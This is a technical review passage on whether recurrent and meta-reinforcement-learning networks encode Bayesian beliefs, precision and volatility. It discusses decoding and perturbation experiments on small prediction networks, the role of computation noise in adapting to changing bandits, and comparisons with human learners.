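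Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured the mutual information between hidden states and beliefs during training, which is the number of bits that one provides about the other. They trained networks with five kinds of recurrent unit to estimate the value of each action in mazes and on a simulated mountainside, where the agent's own situation, such as its position, was hidden.

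In a maze with a corridor of length 50, an optimal agent's belief contains about 6.7 bits. The mutual information between the networks' hidden states and this belief rose with training, and no network below 5 bits reached the maximum reward. Across networks and stages of training, the correlation between mutual information and reward was 0.82 in this maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other tasks. Lambrechts and colleagues then added hidden variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. As training went on, the hidden states contained less information about these variables.

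This last finding suggests a control for the volatility units, which is to train an agent in an environment where knowing the volatility brings no extra reward. Its activity should then lose information about volatility. If a third of its units still pass the test, passing is weak evidence that the network uses the information in those units. Mutual information cannot distinguish a belief from a learning-rate variable, because converting one set of numbers into another without loss leaves it unchanged, as with the counts and the learning rate above.

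### Is the belief all that the network holds?

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, used a stricter comparison. They treated the trained network and the ideal learner as machines whose states change with every input. Machine A simulates machine B if every state of B can be translated into a state of A, after which both go through matching states and produce matching outputs. If each can simulate the other, they carry out the same computation.

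The comparison covered ten prediction tasks and four bandits, with episodes of 20 steps. It went as follows:

1. Give the network and the ideal learner exactly the same inputs.
2. Reduce the network's state to as many dimensions as the ideal learner's state has.
3. Train a second network to translate the states of one machine into the states of the other.
4. On new episodes, measure how far the translated states and their outputs are from the real ones.
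5. Repeat in the opposite direction.

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal learners. Mikulik and colleagues could translate network states into ideal states with only small errors in both states and outputs. The opposite translation was less successful. When they put states rebuilt from the ideal learner's belief into the network, its outputs had noticeable errors in some tasks.

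They suspect that the networks keep distinctions that the ideal learner drops. For example, an ideal learner has the same counts after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the network may end up in two different states because training doesn't reward it for merging them.

Decoding a belief from a network's states does not prove that the network learned to compute it. On the bandit tasks, the states of networks with random weights could be translated into ideal beliefs about as accurately as those of trained networks. A large random network maps almost every history to a different state, so a flexible translator can compute the belief from the history on its own. The 2018 volatility decoder was a linear regression, which can do much less computation, but fitting it to an untrained LSTM would still be a useful control. Low dimensionality does not prove learning either. The two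 to four dimensions kept in step 2 captured 88% to 97% of the variance in trained networks and 93% to 98% in untrained ones.

None of these tasks changed during an episode, so the ideal learning rate could only fall. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* extends the comparison to bandits in which each arm switches independently between a good and a poor state. In the main version, an arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the poor state, and has a 10% chance of switching after each trial. The ideal learner only needs to track the probability that each arm is in its good state. Its learning rate for the arm it plays is about 0.41 when it is as sure as it can be of the arm's state, and 0.64 when it is undecided. The rate varies even though the learner does not represent volatility, which is constant.

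Standard RL² agents came close to the ideal reward on these bandits. Predicting the ideal belief from their recurrent activity gave a mean squared error of 0.0003, while predicting the activity from the belief gave an error of 0.10. These errors are on different scales, since one concerns probabilities and the other unit activity, but the second stayed high after training in all the tasks. As in the earlier study, the network's memory holds other information in addition to the belief.

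Other agents in the study had a recurrent network trained only to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate network that used its output to choose actions. A narrow layer between the two networks matched the ideal belief more closely than the same layer did in standard agents. But this layer has no memory of its own. The recurrent units hold the state that determines the next update, and their match to the ideal belief was poorer in both kinds of agent.

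Surplus memory may matter when conditions change. In one task, agents had to use unreliable sounds to work out which of two doors hid a tiger that moved from time to time. They trained with sounds that were right 70% of the time, then were tested with sounds that were right 80% of the time. Standard agents scored −25.6, while the predictive agents scored −15.9, which was near the optimum. The 2018 agent was also tested on blocks unlike those in its training, so its surplus activity could have affected the learning rate there even if it was harmless in training.

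### Telling a belief from a learning-rate variable

These studies make it likely that an agent trained on varying volatility holds something close to a belief about that volatility. None tested such an agent or measured how far an outcome would move the network's estimate when the network starts in a given state. The belief account makes specific predictions about that movement, which differ from those of an account based on a simpler learning-rate variable.

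The order of wins and losses provides one test. An ideal learner for the 2018 training environment starts out knowing that the left arm is currently better, but is undecided about whether the environment is calm or volatile. The table shows its learning rate after six more outcomes on that arm, ignoring the small chance that the environment switches between calm and volatile during those outcomes. The last column gives the learning rate of the two-variable learner from the previous section, which responds to average surprise.

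| Outcomes | Odds of volatile to calm | Learning rate, ideal learner | Learning rate, surprise average |
|---|---|---|---|
| loss, loss, loss, win, win, win | 2.5 to 1 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| loss, win, loss, win, loss, win | 1 to 103 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Both sequences contain three wins and three losses. The ideal learner responds strongly to the next outcome after the first sequence and almost ignores it after the second, while a learner using the surprise average responds slightly more after the second. An experimenter could feed both sequences to the frozen agent and compare its responses to one more win or loss. If the agent responded like the ideal learner, that would rule out a simple surprise signal. But training could also produce a learning-rate variable that depends on the order of outcomes, so this test alone would not establish the belief account.

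A sharper test would use pairs of histories that give the ideal learner nearly the same belief but leave the network in different states, as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads may do. If the belief alone determines the update, the network's responses to a win and to a loss should differ by the same amount after both histories. If the network also keeps a separate trace, such as a fading average of recent errors, that amount should change from one history to the other, and it should change more when the traces are further apart.

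The closest result to this is Ji-An and colleagues' finding that one preference could lead to slightly different moves. The switching probability was fixed in their task, so the ideal belief was a single number. On a task with varying volatility, the pairs would have to match in both the preference and the probability of volatility.

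## A causal test of gating and precision in small prediction networks

Foucault and Meyniel (2021) trained small networks, simpler than meta-RL agents, to predict sequences of 0s and 1s. With the weights frozen, they shifted the activity that carries precision and measured how strongly the networks responded to the next observation. The networks made no choices and earned no reward, and in most of the experiments the hidden probability changed at a fixed average rate of once every 75 observations. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on the volatility units of a meta-RL agent.

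### The task and the four architectures

On each step, a network receives a 0 or a 1 and outputs the probability that the next observation will be a 1. The true probability starts at a random value between 0 and 1, and on each step it has a 1 in 75 chance of jumping to a new random value. A sequence of 380 observations therefore contains about five jumps. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability the network assigns to the actual observations. The weights then stay frozen, as in meta-RL, and the network has to estimate the current probability from each new sequence and detect whether it has just changed.

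The complete network has 11 GRU units, each with its own gates and with connections to all the others. Foucault and Meyniel compared it with three versions that each lack one feature:

- **No gating.** Each unit replaces its old activity with a newly computed value on every step.
- **No lateral connections.** Each unit receives the observation and its own previous activity, but nothing from the other units. It keeps its gates.
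- **No recurrent training.** The weights into and between the recurrent units keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the output weights.

They trained 20 networks of each version from different random starting points. Beforehand, they searched for good training settings separately for each version, trying 60 combinations with ten networks each. This makes it less likely that a version did badly just because the settings suited a different one.

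### Performance and learning rates after a change

Foucault and Meyniel scored each network on a scale where always predicting 0.5 scores 0% and the ideal learner, which knows the rules of the environment, scores 100%. The complete networks averaged 99%. A delta rule with the best fixed learning rate fell about ten times as far short of the ideal as the complete networks did, and a rule that counts 0s and 1s while gradually discounting older observations fell about five times as far short.

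| Version | Loss of performance, in percentage points | Mutual information between precision and prediction | Did shifting precision change the next learning rate as predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 0.7 | yes |
| No gating | 5.5 | 5.2 | no |
| No lateral connections | 2.9 | 1.3 | no |
| No recurrent training | 11.0 | 1.9 | no |

(The last two columns belong to the analyses described below.)

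Foucault and Meyniel also calculated the effective learning rate at every step, because the overall score doesn't show how a network adapts. They averaged it over 10,000 sequences in which the jumps came at the same steps. After each jump, the complete networks' learning rate peaked at the same time as the ideal learner's and almost as high. The delta rule's learning rate was constant by definition, and the fading counts' learning rate hardly changed.

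The three reduced versions still raised their learning rates after a jump, but the rates peaked lower and earlier, and were higher between jumps. These versions were therefore too sensitive between jumps and not sensitive enough after them, the same compromise found in a delta rule with a fixed learning rate.

### Precision in the networks' activity

An ideal learner's rate peaks after a jump because its precision drops. To test whether the networks used precision too, Foucault and Meyniel trained a decoder to predict the ideal learner's precision from a weighted sum of the 11 activities. They used 900 sequences to fit the decoder and 100 new ones to test it. In the complete networks, the decoded precision had a median correlation of 0.82 with the ideal learner's, although training had rewarded the networks only for accurate predictions.

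The decoded precision also had a correlation of −0.79 with the networks' next learning rate, so the networks learned faster when precision was low. For the ideal learner, the correlation is −0.88 rather than −1 because the learning rate also depends on the prediction and its relationship to precision is nonlinear.

That dependence on the prediction is a problem for any decoder. In the reply to the journal's reviewers, Foucault and Meyniel point out that even an ideal learner tends to be more precise when its prediction is near 0 or 1. Suppose two learners have each seen ten observations from a source that never changes. One saw five 1s and the other saw ten:

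| Observations | Prediction | Standard deviation | Precision | Next learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five 1s, five 0s | 0.50 | 0.14 | 1.98 | 0.077 |
| ten 1s | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.57 | 0.077 |

The second learner is more precise, but both have the same learning rate. Only a difference in precision at the same prediction changes how far the next observation should move the estimate. A decoder could recover some of the precision even from a network that held only its prediction, because extreme predictions tend to be precise.

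The ungated networks came close to this. The mutual information between their decoded precision and their prediction was 5.2, compared with 0.7 in the complete networks and 0.6 in the ideal learner. The same difference appears in plots of the networks' activity. Foucault and Meyniel gave the networks a streak of 1s after several different histories and compared the moments when the ideal learner's predictions had become about equal. The ideal learner's precision still differed at those moments, and so did the precision decoded from a complete network. Where that precision was lower, the complete network's prediction moved further over the next three steps. In an ungated network, the paths of activity largely overlapped.

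### Shifting precision while holding the prediction fixed

These results are all correlations, so the networks might never use the activity that the decoder reads.

To test this, Foucault and Meyniel changed the activity directly. A network's prediction depends on a weighted sum of its activities, and so does the decoded precision, but the two sums have different weights. With 11 units, there are many ways to change one sum without changing the other. The procedure went as follows:

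1. Run the frozen network on a sequence up to a randomly chosen step.
2. Choose by how much to raise or lower the decoded precision.
3. Take the decoder's weights and subtract the part that lies along the prediction's weights. A shift in the remaining direction changes the decoded precision but not the current prediction.
4. Scale this shift to give the chosen change in precision.
5. Add a random shift that affects neither the precision nor the prediction, of whatever length makes the total shift the same size every time.
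6. Add the total to the network's activity, feed in the next observation of the sequence and calculate the learning rate.
7. Subtract the learning rate that the undisturbed network had at the same step.

They repeated this for 1,000 steps drawn from 300 sequences, with five levels of change in precision.

A constructed example with three units shows why steps 3 and 5 are needed. Suppose the prediction depends on the sum of the first two activities, and the decoded precision is the sum of the first and third. The aim is to raise the precision by 0.3:

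| Shift | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Effect on the prediction's sum | Effect on precision | Size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the decoder's weights | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| After step 4 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| After step 5 | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The first shift would also raise the prediction, and therefore the prediction error on the next step, so a change in the learning rate would be hard to interpret. The second avoids this problem, but a larger change in precision would need a larger shift, and a network might respond to the size of the shift alone. The final shifts are all the same size, so size can't explain a difference between levels.

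In the complete networks, lowering the precision raised the next learning rate, raising the precision lowered it, and larger changes in precision had larger effects. This relationship disappeared in the three reduced versions. Its slope in the complete networks differed from its slope in each reduced version by more than 1.3 standard deviations. These tests counted each network as one data point, which avoids the false positives that slow activity could have caused in the 2018 unit analysis.

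The tests concern the direction and slope of the effect, but the ideal learner also predicts its size. For a given prediction, its learning rate is proportional to the variance of its estimate, so lowering the precision by 0.35 should roughly double the learning rate. Comparing the networks' response with this prediction would test more strictly whether they weight observations as an ideal learner does.

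### Why this is stronger evidence than decoding

The disturbed and undisturbed networks have the same weights, have seen the same observations and receive the same next one. Their predictions are also equal at the moment of the shift. Past surprises, slow drift and position in the sequence therefore cannot explain why their learning rates differ. Only their activity differs, so some of the activity along the shifted direction must affect the next update.

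The networks without recurrent training are a useful control because Mikulik and colleagues could recover an ideal learner's beliefs even from networks with random weights. The perturbation is a stricter test, since a network must also respond to the activity in the right way, which the networks with random recurrent weights failed to do.

The null result in the ungated networks is harder to interpret. Their decoded precision was so closely tied to the prediction that shifting one without the other probably put them in states they rarely reach on their own. The result is consistent with their having no separate precision signal. But it doesn't rule out that they adjust their learning rate through activity that a linear decoder misses, since they still showed small peaks after a jump.

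The calculated learning rate can also change when the network's sensitivity to observations stays the same, as in the earlier two-unit example. If the current prediction is 0.5 and the shift raises the next prediction by 0.02 regardless of the observation, the calculated learning rate rises by 0.04 after a 1 and falls by 0.04 after a 0. These effects should mostly cancel over 1,000 steps, because the task is symmetric between 0s and 1s. Running the network from each shifted state once with a 0 and once with a 1 would remove them completely.

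The experiment also does not determine whether the network stores a belief or a learning rate, because a network that stored a learning rate directly, with no representation of uncertainty, would respond to the same shift in the same way.

### Sequences with more structure

In another experiment relevant to that choice, Foucault and Meyniel trained new networks on sequences with two hidden probabilities, the probability that a 0 follows a 0 and the probability that a 1 follows a 1. Each could jump independently of the other. The complete networks reached 98% of the ideal, and a decoder could recover both probabilities from their activity at once, with correlations of 0.97, even though each prediction depends on only one of them. The decoder recovered the two precisions less accurately, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.76.

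Networks missing these features lost more performance here than in the simpler task. Removing lateral connections lowered performance by 18.5 percentage points, compared with 2.9 there. Removing gating lowered it by 11.2 points, and leaving the recurrent weights untrained lowered it by 29.9. Keeping two estimates apart and updating the right one requires a unit's response to depend on what other units hold, so it makes sense that isolated units did so badly.

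In another version, both probabilities jumped at the same time. A learner that notices a change in one should then also become less sure of the other, even with no new evidence about it. To test for this, Foucault and Meyniel gave each network 74 observations in which, for example, a 1 rarely followed a 1, and recorded what it would predict after a 0. They then fed in a long streak of 1s, which suggests a jump, and recorded the same prediction again. Complete networks trained on simultaneous jumps changed this prediction more than those trained on independent jumps. None of the reduced networks showed this difference at any streak length.

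A delta rule for each probability couldn't do this at any learning rate, because the streak never shows what follows a 0 and so provides no prediction error for updating the other estimate. The complete networks must represent something closer to a belief that a change has occurred, which affects the estimates as well as the size of updates. But this evidence comes from behaviour in a different task, and nobody shifted the precision in these networks.

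### How many units gating saves

On the simple task, complete networks with only three units reached 99% of the best performance that larger ones achieved. Foucault and Meyniel also trained ungated networks with up to 1,000 units. The largest reached 97.6% of the ideal, while a gated network with 11 units reached 99%.

The shortfall of the ungated networks shrank slowly with size, following a power law:

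shortfall = c/Nᵃ

where N is the number of units, and c and a are constants. Fitted to networks of 2 to 45 units, this formula predicted 97.8% for 1,000 units, which is close to the actual result. The published scores imply that ten times as many units reduce the shortfall by only about 40%. On this trend, an ungated network would need more than 10,000 units to match 11 gated ones. No one trained a network of that size for the comparison, and the estimate assumes that the trend continues well beyond the largest network tested.

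The journal's reviewers objected that such a comparison cannot show that gating is necessary. Earlier work had suggested that gates mainly make networks easier to train, and that large ungated networks can match gated ones with enough tuning. Foucault and Meyniel agreed that they had not shown gating to be necessary, and rewrote the paper to claim only that it allows a simple solution with few units. They argued that training difficulty was unlikely to explain the performance gap, because their search for better settings had stopped producing improvements.

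The ungated network also has no built-in tendency to retain its activity. A unit with a constant leak, which keeps a fixed fraction of its old activity on each step, could average over observations without gates. Foucault and Meyniel mention this design but did not test it. Testing it would help separate the benefit of memory from the benefit of adjusting that memory, since the ungated network lacks a built-in form of both.

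### Precision and volatility

The perturbation experiment concerns the fast adjustment to a suspected change. The jump probability was fixed at 1 in 75, so the networks did not need to estimate how volatile the current sequence was. The ideal learner they were compared with didn't estimate it either. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* likewise distinguishes a known, constant speed of change from one that may itself change.

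A learner's estimate can be imprecise even when the learner believes that volatility is zero. In the earlier example of an arm whose reward probability had been 0.8, two losses in a row raised the standard deviation of the change-point learner's estimate to 0.23 and its learning rate to 0.24. A learner that has seen one win and one loss on a new arm, which it knows will never change, is almost as uncertain and learns at a similar speed, with a standard deviation of 0.22 and a learning rate of 0.20.

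Foucault and Meyniel varied the jump probability between training environments. Networks trained with more frequent jumps updated their predictions more overall in the test, as the ideal learner for such an environment does. That adjustment came from training, so the difference between a fast and a slow network was in the weights. The DeepMind agents, by contrast, had to adapt to calm and volatile periods with a single set of frozen weights.

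The networks also kept predicting well when the jump probability differed between training and test. (Networks trained on the two-probability sequences also did well on sequences with one, though the reverse transfer was much poorer.) But a network can cope with a new jump probability without estimating it. In the earlier six-loss example, a learner that assumed one change in 500 trials needed only one more loss to suspect a change than a learner that assumed one in 50. The fast adjustment alone can therefore handle a good deal of variation in volatility.

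To test for a slow estimate, an experimenter could train networks on sequences with different jump probabilities, fit a decoder for the jump probability, and shift the activity along the decoder's direction while holding the prediction and the precision fixed. In an ideal learner, this shift would affect how many surprises it took to infer a change, but not the next learning rate, which the prediction and the precision already determine. If a network showed the same pattern, that would be direct evidence that its activity carries a volatility estimate and that the network uses it.

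### From prediction to reward

The DeepMind agents differed from these networks in ways that could change what training produces. A network trained to predict pays for every inaccurate probability. If the true probability is 0.9, a prediction of 0.7 is costly even though it is on the right side of 0.5. On a plain mirrored bandit, an agent that always takes the better-looking arm chooses left in both cases and earns the same reward. It may therefore get by with a cruder estimate, and a cruder representation of precision. (The 2018 agent had more reason to be accurate, because the points on offer changed from trial to trial.)

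An agent also affects which data it gets. The prediction networks received the next observation whatever they predicted, whereas a bandit agent sees only the outcome of the arm it chose. If the arms are independent, the agent's precision about a neglected arm should fall over time even without any surprise, though mirrored arms largely remove this difference. Acting may also matter in other ways, at least for people. Weiss, Chambon and colleagues (2021), in *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*, gave volunteers two forms of a reversal task and found that they treated the same environment as more stable when they learned about it by acting than when they inferred it from cues.

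Outcomes that vary in size are also untested. Foucault and Meyniel (2024) found that a single outcome of surprising size can make people discard their old estimate immediately. Shifting the precision before an observation arrives would not capture that response, because it depends on the observation itself.

Interventions on precision in reward-trained agents are hard to find, though researchers have used similar methods on other variables. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) describes experiments on networks that had to remember a left or right choice during a delay. The experimenters found directions in the activity by averaging the difference between right and left trials. They then pushed the activity along these directions at one of three moments early in the delay and counted how often the network's final output flipped to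 the other choice. They varied the strength and sign of the push, much as Foucault and Meyniel varied the change in precision. But the flips measure whether the memory survived, not how much weight the network gives to new evidence.

The type of network is a smaller obstacle. Foucault and Meyniel also trained LSTM networks, the type that Wang and colleagues used, and these performed as well as the GRUs, at 99% on the simple task and 98% on the one with two probabilities. However, they note in their reply to reviewers that the LSTM's memory cells rule out some of the interventions that work on a GRU. An LSTM with 11 units has 22 state variables, and shifting only the 11 outputs would leave the memory cells unchanged. A test on the DeepMind agent would have to shift cells and outputs together and check that the agent's preference between the arms stayed the same.

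## Learning rates that adapt without training on volatility

All the networks described so far that learned faster in changing conditions were trained on data that changed. The DeepMind agents were trained on both calm and volatile periods. Foucault and Meyniel's prediction networks could handle rates of change they hadn't been trained on, but their training sequences did change occasionally. In *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, Findling and Wyart (2024) trained networks only on bandits that never changed within a game, then froze the weights and tested the networks on bandits that did. Networks with random noise in their activity had a higher fitted learning rate in the volatile test than in the stable one, while networks without noise did not.

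### Training on bandits that never change

These networks had 48 ungated tanh units. Like the DeepMind agents, they received their last action and last reward as inputs. Each network trained on 50,000 games of 100 trials. In every game, one arm gave a reward with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, and only the position of the better arm differed between games. Training used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes actions more probable when larger rewards follow them.

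On every trial, the noisy networks added a new random number to each unit's total input before applying tanh. Findling and Wyart trained 50 networks at each of several noise levels. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 gave the best results on the changing bandits, and performance was worse with either less or more noise.

All the networks played the training task optimally. When the arms swapped halfway through a 50-trial game, the noisy networks soon switched, but the noise-free ones struggled to leave the arm they had settled on. Findling and Wyart then compared a stable bandit with one whose arms swapped every 25 trials. The better arm gave a reward with probability 0.8 in both, so they differed in volatility but not in outcome noise. This makes the comparison cleaner than the 2018 DeepMind experiment. They fitted a delta rule to each condition separately, with both α and β free.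 Only the noisy networks had a higher α in the volatile condition.

A network that stays with the old arm is acting reasonably by the standards of its training. An ideal learner that is certain the arms never swap would see about 22 more wins than losses in 25 trials on an arm that pays with probability 0.95. After the swap, this surplus would shrink only as fast as it grew, so the learner would still be catching up at the end of the 50-trial game.

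The Kalman filter suggests one reason why noise could help. If a learner's stored estimate picks up a random error with variance q on every trial, its uncertainty grows by q, just as it would if the hidden average had drifted with variance q. The best learning rate then settles above zero even if the hidden average never changes, whereas with a perfect memory it would keep falling. Training with noise therefore rewards a network for continuing to learn from new outcomes. But this argument predicts the same learning rate for stable and volatile bandits, so it can't explain why the rates differ.

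### How noise could release a settled preference

Findling and Wyart's explanation of the difference goes like this:

1. After a run of wins, the network's activity settles into a state that favours one arm. Prediction errors are small, and the activity changes little from trial to trial.
2. After a swap, the usual choice starts to lose. The prediction errors become large, and so do the updates to the activity.
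3. Larger updates carry more noise along the decision axis, the direction in the activity that separates the two choices.
4. The noise shakes the activity out of its settled state, and the network can then settle on the other arm.

The third step has the most direct support. Findling and Wyart compared each update with and without its noise along the decision axis, and found that the noise grew with the size of the update. They also fitted three learning models to the networks' choices on bandits with drifting reward probabilities. The model with Weber noise, whose standard deviation is a fixed fraction of the prediction error, fitted better than the models with constant noise or no noise.

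The noise-free networks did register the losses. A linear decoder could read the last reward from their activity, and this signal changed sign after the swap, as it did in the noisy networks. But the change hardly affected their next action.

It is less clear why noise of a constant size at each unit should grow with the update. The squashing function may be part of the answer, since tanh suppresses noise in a unit whose total input is far from zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise has these effects:

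| Total input before noise | Output without noise | Average output with noise | Standard deviation of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

A unit that a loss pulls back from 2 towards 0 would therefore become much noisier at the right moment. This can't be the full explanation, because networks trained without noise have the same tanh, yet when Findling and Wyart added noise to them after training, it didn't grow with the update in the same way. Training with noise must have arranged the weights so that the noise mostly cancels out when the network is sure of its choice. Findling and Wyart suggest this too, but they leave the exact mechanism to future work.

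A constructed example with one unit shows how constant noise can have such a selective effect. Positive activity means that the unit chooses left, and the unit follows the rule

hₜ₊₁ = tanh(2hₜ + push + noise)

where the push is +0.5 after a win on the left and −0.5 after a loss there. After a long run of wins, h settles near 0.99. Without noise, even an endless run of losses only lowers it to 0.80, so the unit chooses left forever. With a noise level of 0.5, a single loss still has well under a 1% chance of making the unit switch, but after nine losses in a row the chance that it has switched is roughly one half. The rule contains no estimate of volatility. Long runs of losses are simply more common when the arms swap.

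### Removing the noise after training

Noise could lead training to better weights, or it could help the finished network while it plays. To separate these effects, Findling and Wyart switched the noise off after training. The networks then took longer to adjust to a swap, so the noise was helping during play.

Other forms of randomness didn't match the benefit of computation noise. Dropout, which disables a random selection of units during training, also improved performance on the changing bandits, most of all when it disabled half the units. These networks performed even better once the experimenters turned dropout off, so its benefit came entirely from its effect on the weights. They still performed worse than the networks with computation noise in the volatile condition. Rewarding networks for choosing more randomly, which adds noise to the choice instead of the memory, didn't help on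 the changed task.

The comparison between dropout and computation noise isn't quite even, because the same units stayed silent for a whole game, whereas the noise changed on every trial. Dropout redrawn on every trial would be a closer match.

Findling and Wyart found a similar benefit from noise in a task without bandits. Networks saw one symbol at a time while learning how reliably each of eight symbols predicted the rewarded action, and then faced sequences of different symbols. Noise-free networks based their decision on the first symbol alone, while noisy ones combined evidence across symbols. At the best noise level, the noisy networks chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 92% for an ideal learner and 85% for the best dropout networks. Here too, removing the noise after training made them much worse.

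When Findling and Wyart trained networks on the volatile bandit instead, noisy and noise-free networks performed almost equally well, and both had a higher fitted learning rate under volatility. Switching off the noise now improved performance. The one-unit example suggests why, since the unit switches at the fourth loss without noise if its connection to itself is 1.5 instead of 2. Training on volatile bandits can produce weights like these, which training on fixed bandits does not favor, and the noise then only causes errors.

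The slower reversals may have another explanation. Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, trained networks to compute simple functions and to steer a particle through a maze. When they added noise inside the squashing function, as Findling and Wyart did, the networks performed best at the noise level they had trained with. Without that noise, the networks made systematic errors, such as stopping the particle short of its destination. The noise had shifted the average activity at which the networks settled, and training had adjusted the weights to that shift. When the noise was added after the squashing function, the networks performed best with no noise.

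Those networks learned from correct answers and used a different squashing function, but tanh allows a similar shift. In the table above, noise lowers the average output of a unit with a total input of 1 from 0.76 to 0.69. This difference matters in the one-unit example, where a unit that used these averages instead of tanh, with no randomness, would still switch after about nine losses. Switching off the noise therefore removes both the random kicks and the gentler average response, so we can't tell from the slower reversals which one the network needed.

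Eckstein and Srinivasan's account fits less well with the finding that networks trained on volatile bandits got better without noise. Their own networks got worse without it on the tasks they had trained on. Still, the effect of removing noise could depend on a network's training. An experimenter could test whether the randomness is needed by giving each unit in a noisy network its average response and no random input. If the network still adapted quickly to reversals, the randomness would be unnecessary.

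### Learning-rate control or random switching?

Under Weber noise, the change in an estimate after a prediction error δ is

αδ + ζ|δ|z

where z is a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ζ is the Weber fraction. Because z is as likely to be positive as negative, this is equivalent to (α + ζz)δ. Weber noise thus amounts to a learning rate that fluctuates at random around α. For networks with noise, the median fitted ζ was 0.20. Combined with an α of 0.1, this would make the learning rate larger than 0.3 on about one trial in six and negative on almost a third of trials. The average would stay at 0.1, however volatile the bandit was.

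This matters for the main result because Findling and Wyart estimated the learning rates with a noise-free delta rule, although their comparison on drifting bandits favoured the model with Weber noise. After a swap, an update that noise happens to make large causes the learner to switch arms, and wins on the new arm help keep it there. A noise-free fit may therefore give a higher α. Simulating a learner with constant α and ζ on both bandits and fitting it in the same way would test this, but the paper's main text reports no such simulation.

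An experimenter could test this more directly by measuring the gap between the networks' preferences after a win and after a loss, as proposed earlier for noise-free agents, but repeating both trials many times with new noise. The average gap would reflect the learning rate, and the spread of preferences after each outcome would reflect the noise. If the average gap were larger for states from volatile games than for states from stable games with the same preference, the networks would be giving outcomes more weight in volatile games. If only the spread were larger, the higher α would come from random switching.

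Even a larger gap would probably reflect the fast adjustment after a swap. Volatility was zero throughout training, so training never rewarded the networks for estimating it or remembering it over a block. People's fitted learning rates can also rise without any obvious sense that conditions have changed. In *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, participants had higher fitted rates in volatile blocks, but their volatility ratings after each block did not differ between conditions.

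### Noise in human learners

The networks performed best with a moderate amount of noise, and Findling and Wyart looked for the same pattern in people. They recruited 230 volunteers online and kept 198 after excluding the poorest performers. Each played 144 trials of a two-armed bandit whose payoffs drifted between 1 and 99 points. The Weber model fitted their choices best, as it had for the networks. People with the lowest fitted noise earned fewer points than those with moderate noise. In contrast, a simulated delta-rule learner with Weber noise did steadily worse as its noise increased.

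The fitted Weber fractions were of a similar size in people and networks:

| Group | Median Weber fraction | Middle half of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy networks | 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.23 |
| 29 people in an earlier laboratory study | 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| 198 people online | 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.52 |
| Best 50 of the online group | 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.45 |

The link between noise and performance is a correlation, because the experiment did not change the amount of noise in participants' brains. People with little fitted noise may differ in other ways too. Someone who mostly repeats earlier choices could look very precise and still earn little, and none of the three fitted models included a tendency to repeat. Findling and Wyart's earlier work also attributed about 30% of the noise fitted to human choices to consistent biases, which are not random. The task had no separate stable and volatile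 conditions, so it cannot show whether noise helps people adjust their learning rate.

An experiment that did compare such conditions gives the noise account little support. In *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023) fitted a Kalman filter with Weber noise to data from 154 people. When payoffs became volatile, participants learned faster and chose more randomly, but their Weber fraction fell. People with a higher Weber fraction switched between arms slightly less (a correlation of −0.14), while switching had a correlation of 0.71 with randomness in the choice itself. A second sample of 142 people gave the same results.

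If noise in learning released people from an outdated preference, noisier learners should switch more. The evidence only partly conflicts with this, because the Weber fraction measures noise relative to the prediction error. Errors are larger when payoffs change, so the total noise could rise even as the fraction falls. Lee and colleagues also found that noisier learners were slightly less accurate, but the correlation of −0.18 is weak enough that an intermediate level of noise could still be best. However, random choice explains people's switching much better than noisy learning does, whereas adding randomness to the networks' choices did not help them.

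### Four arms with drifting payoffs

A learner with several independent arms has to decide when to try the ones it has neglected, and noise could also help with this. This may be why Tuzsus and colleagues found that noise helped even though their networks trained on drifting bandits like those in the test.

The 24 designs covered every combination of ungated or LSTM units, noise or no noise, REINFORCE or advantage actor-critic training, and three settings of a bonus for random choice during training. The best design, the LSTM with noise mentioned earlier, used actor-critic training and no bonus. Comparing it with the 31 men gave a Bayes factor of 4.3 in favour of no difference, which counts as moderate evidence.

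Tuzsus and colleagues also used a different kind of noise from Findling and Wyart's. They made it grow with the change in a network's activity from one trial to the next, which built in the Weber pattern that had emerged from training in the two-armed experiment. They didn't vary the amount of noise, so their comparison can't show whether a moderate level is best here too.

The networks reached human-level performance without exploring as people do. In the fitted models, uncertainty about an arm made people more likely to choose it, with a median bonus of 1.3 points for each point of standard deviation. The networks' median was −0.2, so they slightly avoided uncertain arms. Their strong tendency to repeat choices made up for this because they lost fewer points trying poor arms. Equal scores therefore don't imply that people and networks learn or explore in the same way.

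The networks' activity gave some indication of when they switched arms. Plotted in three dimensions, it formed a cluster for each arm. The clusters overlapped where the network expected little reward, and most switches happened in this overlap. The expected reward correlated strongly with the last reward (r = 0.97), so a poor outcome tended to move the activity into this region. Tuzsus and colleagues compare this with win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy of keeping an arm after a good outcome and leaving it after a bad one, although the networks switched much less often than that strategy would.

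Payoffs in this task varied little around their current average. With the task's settings, the last payoff of a randomly chosen arm has a correlation of about 0.94 with that arm's true average. A network that combined many past outcomes well would therefore also show a high correlation, so the 0.97 correlation doesn't establish that the networks ignored everything before the last trial.

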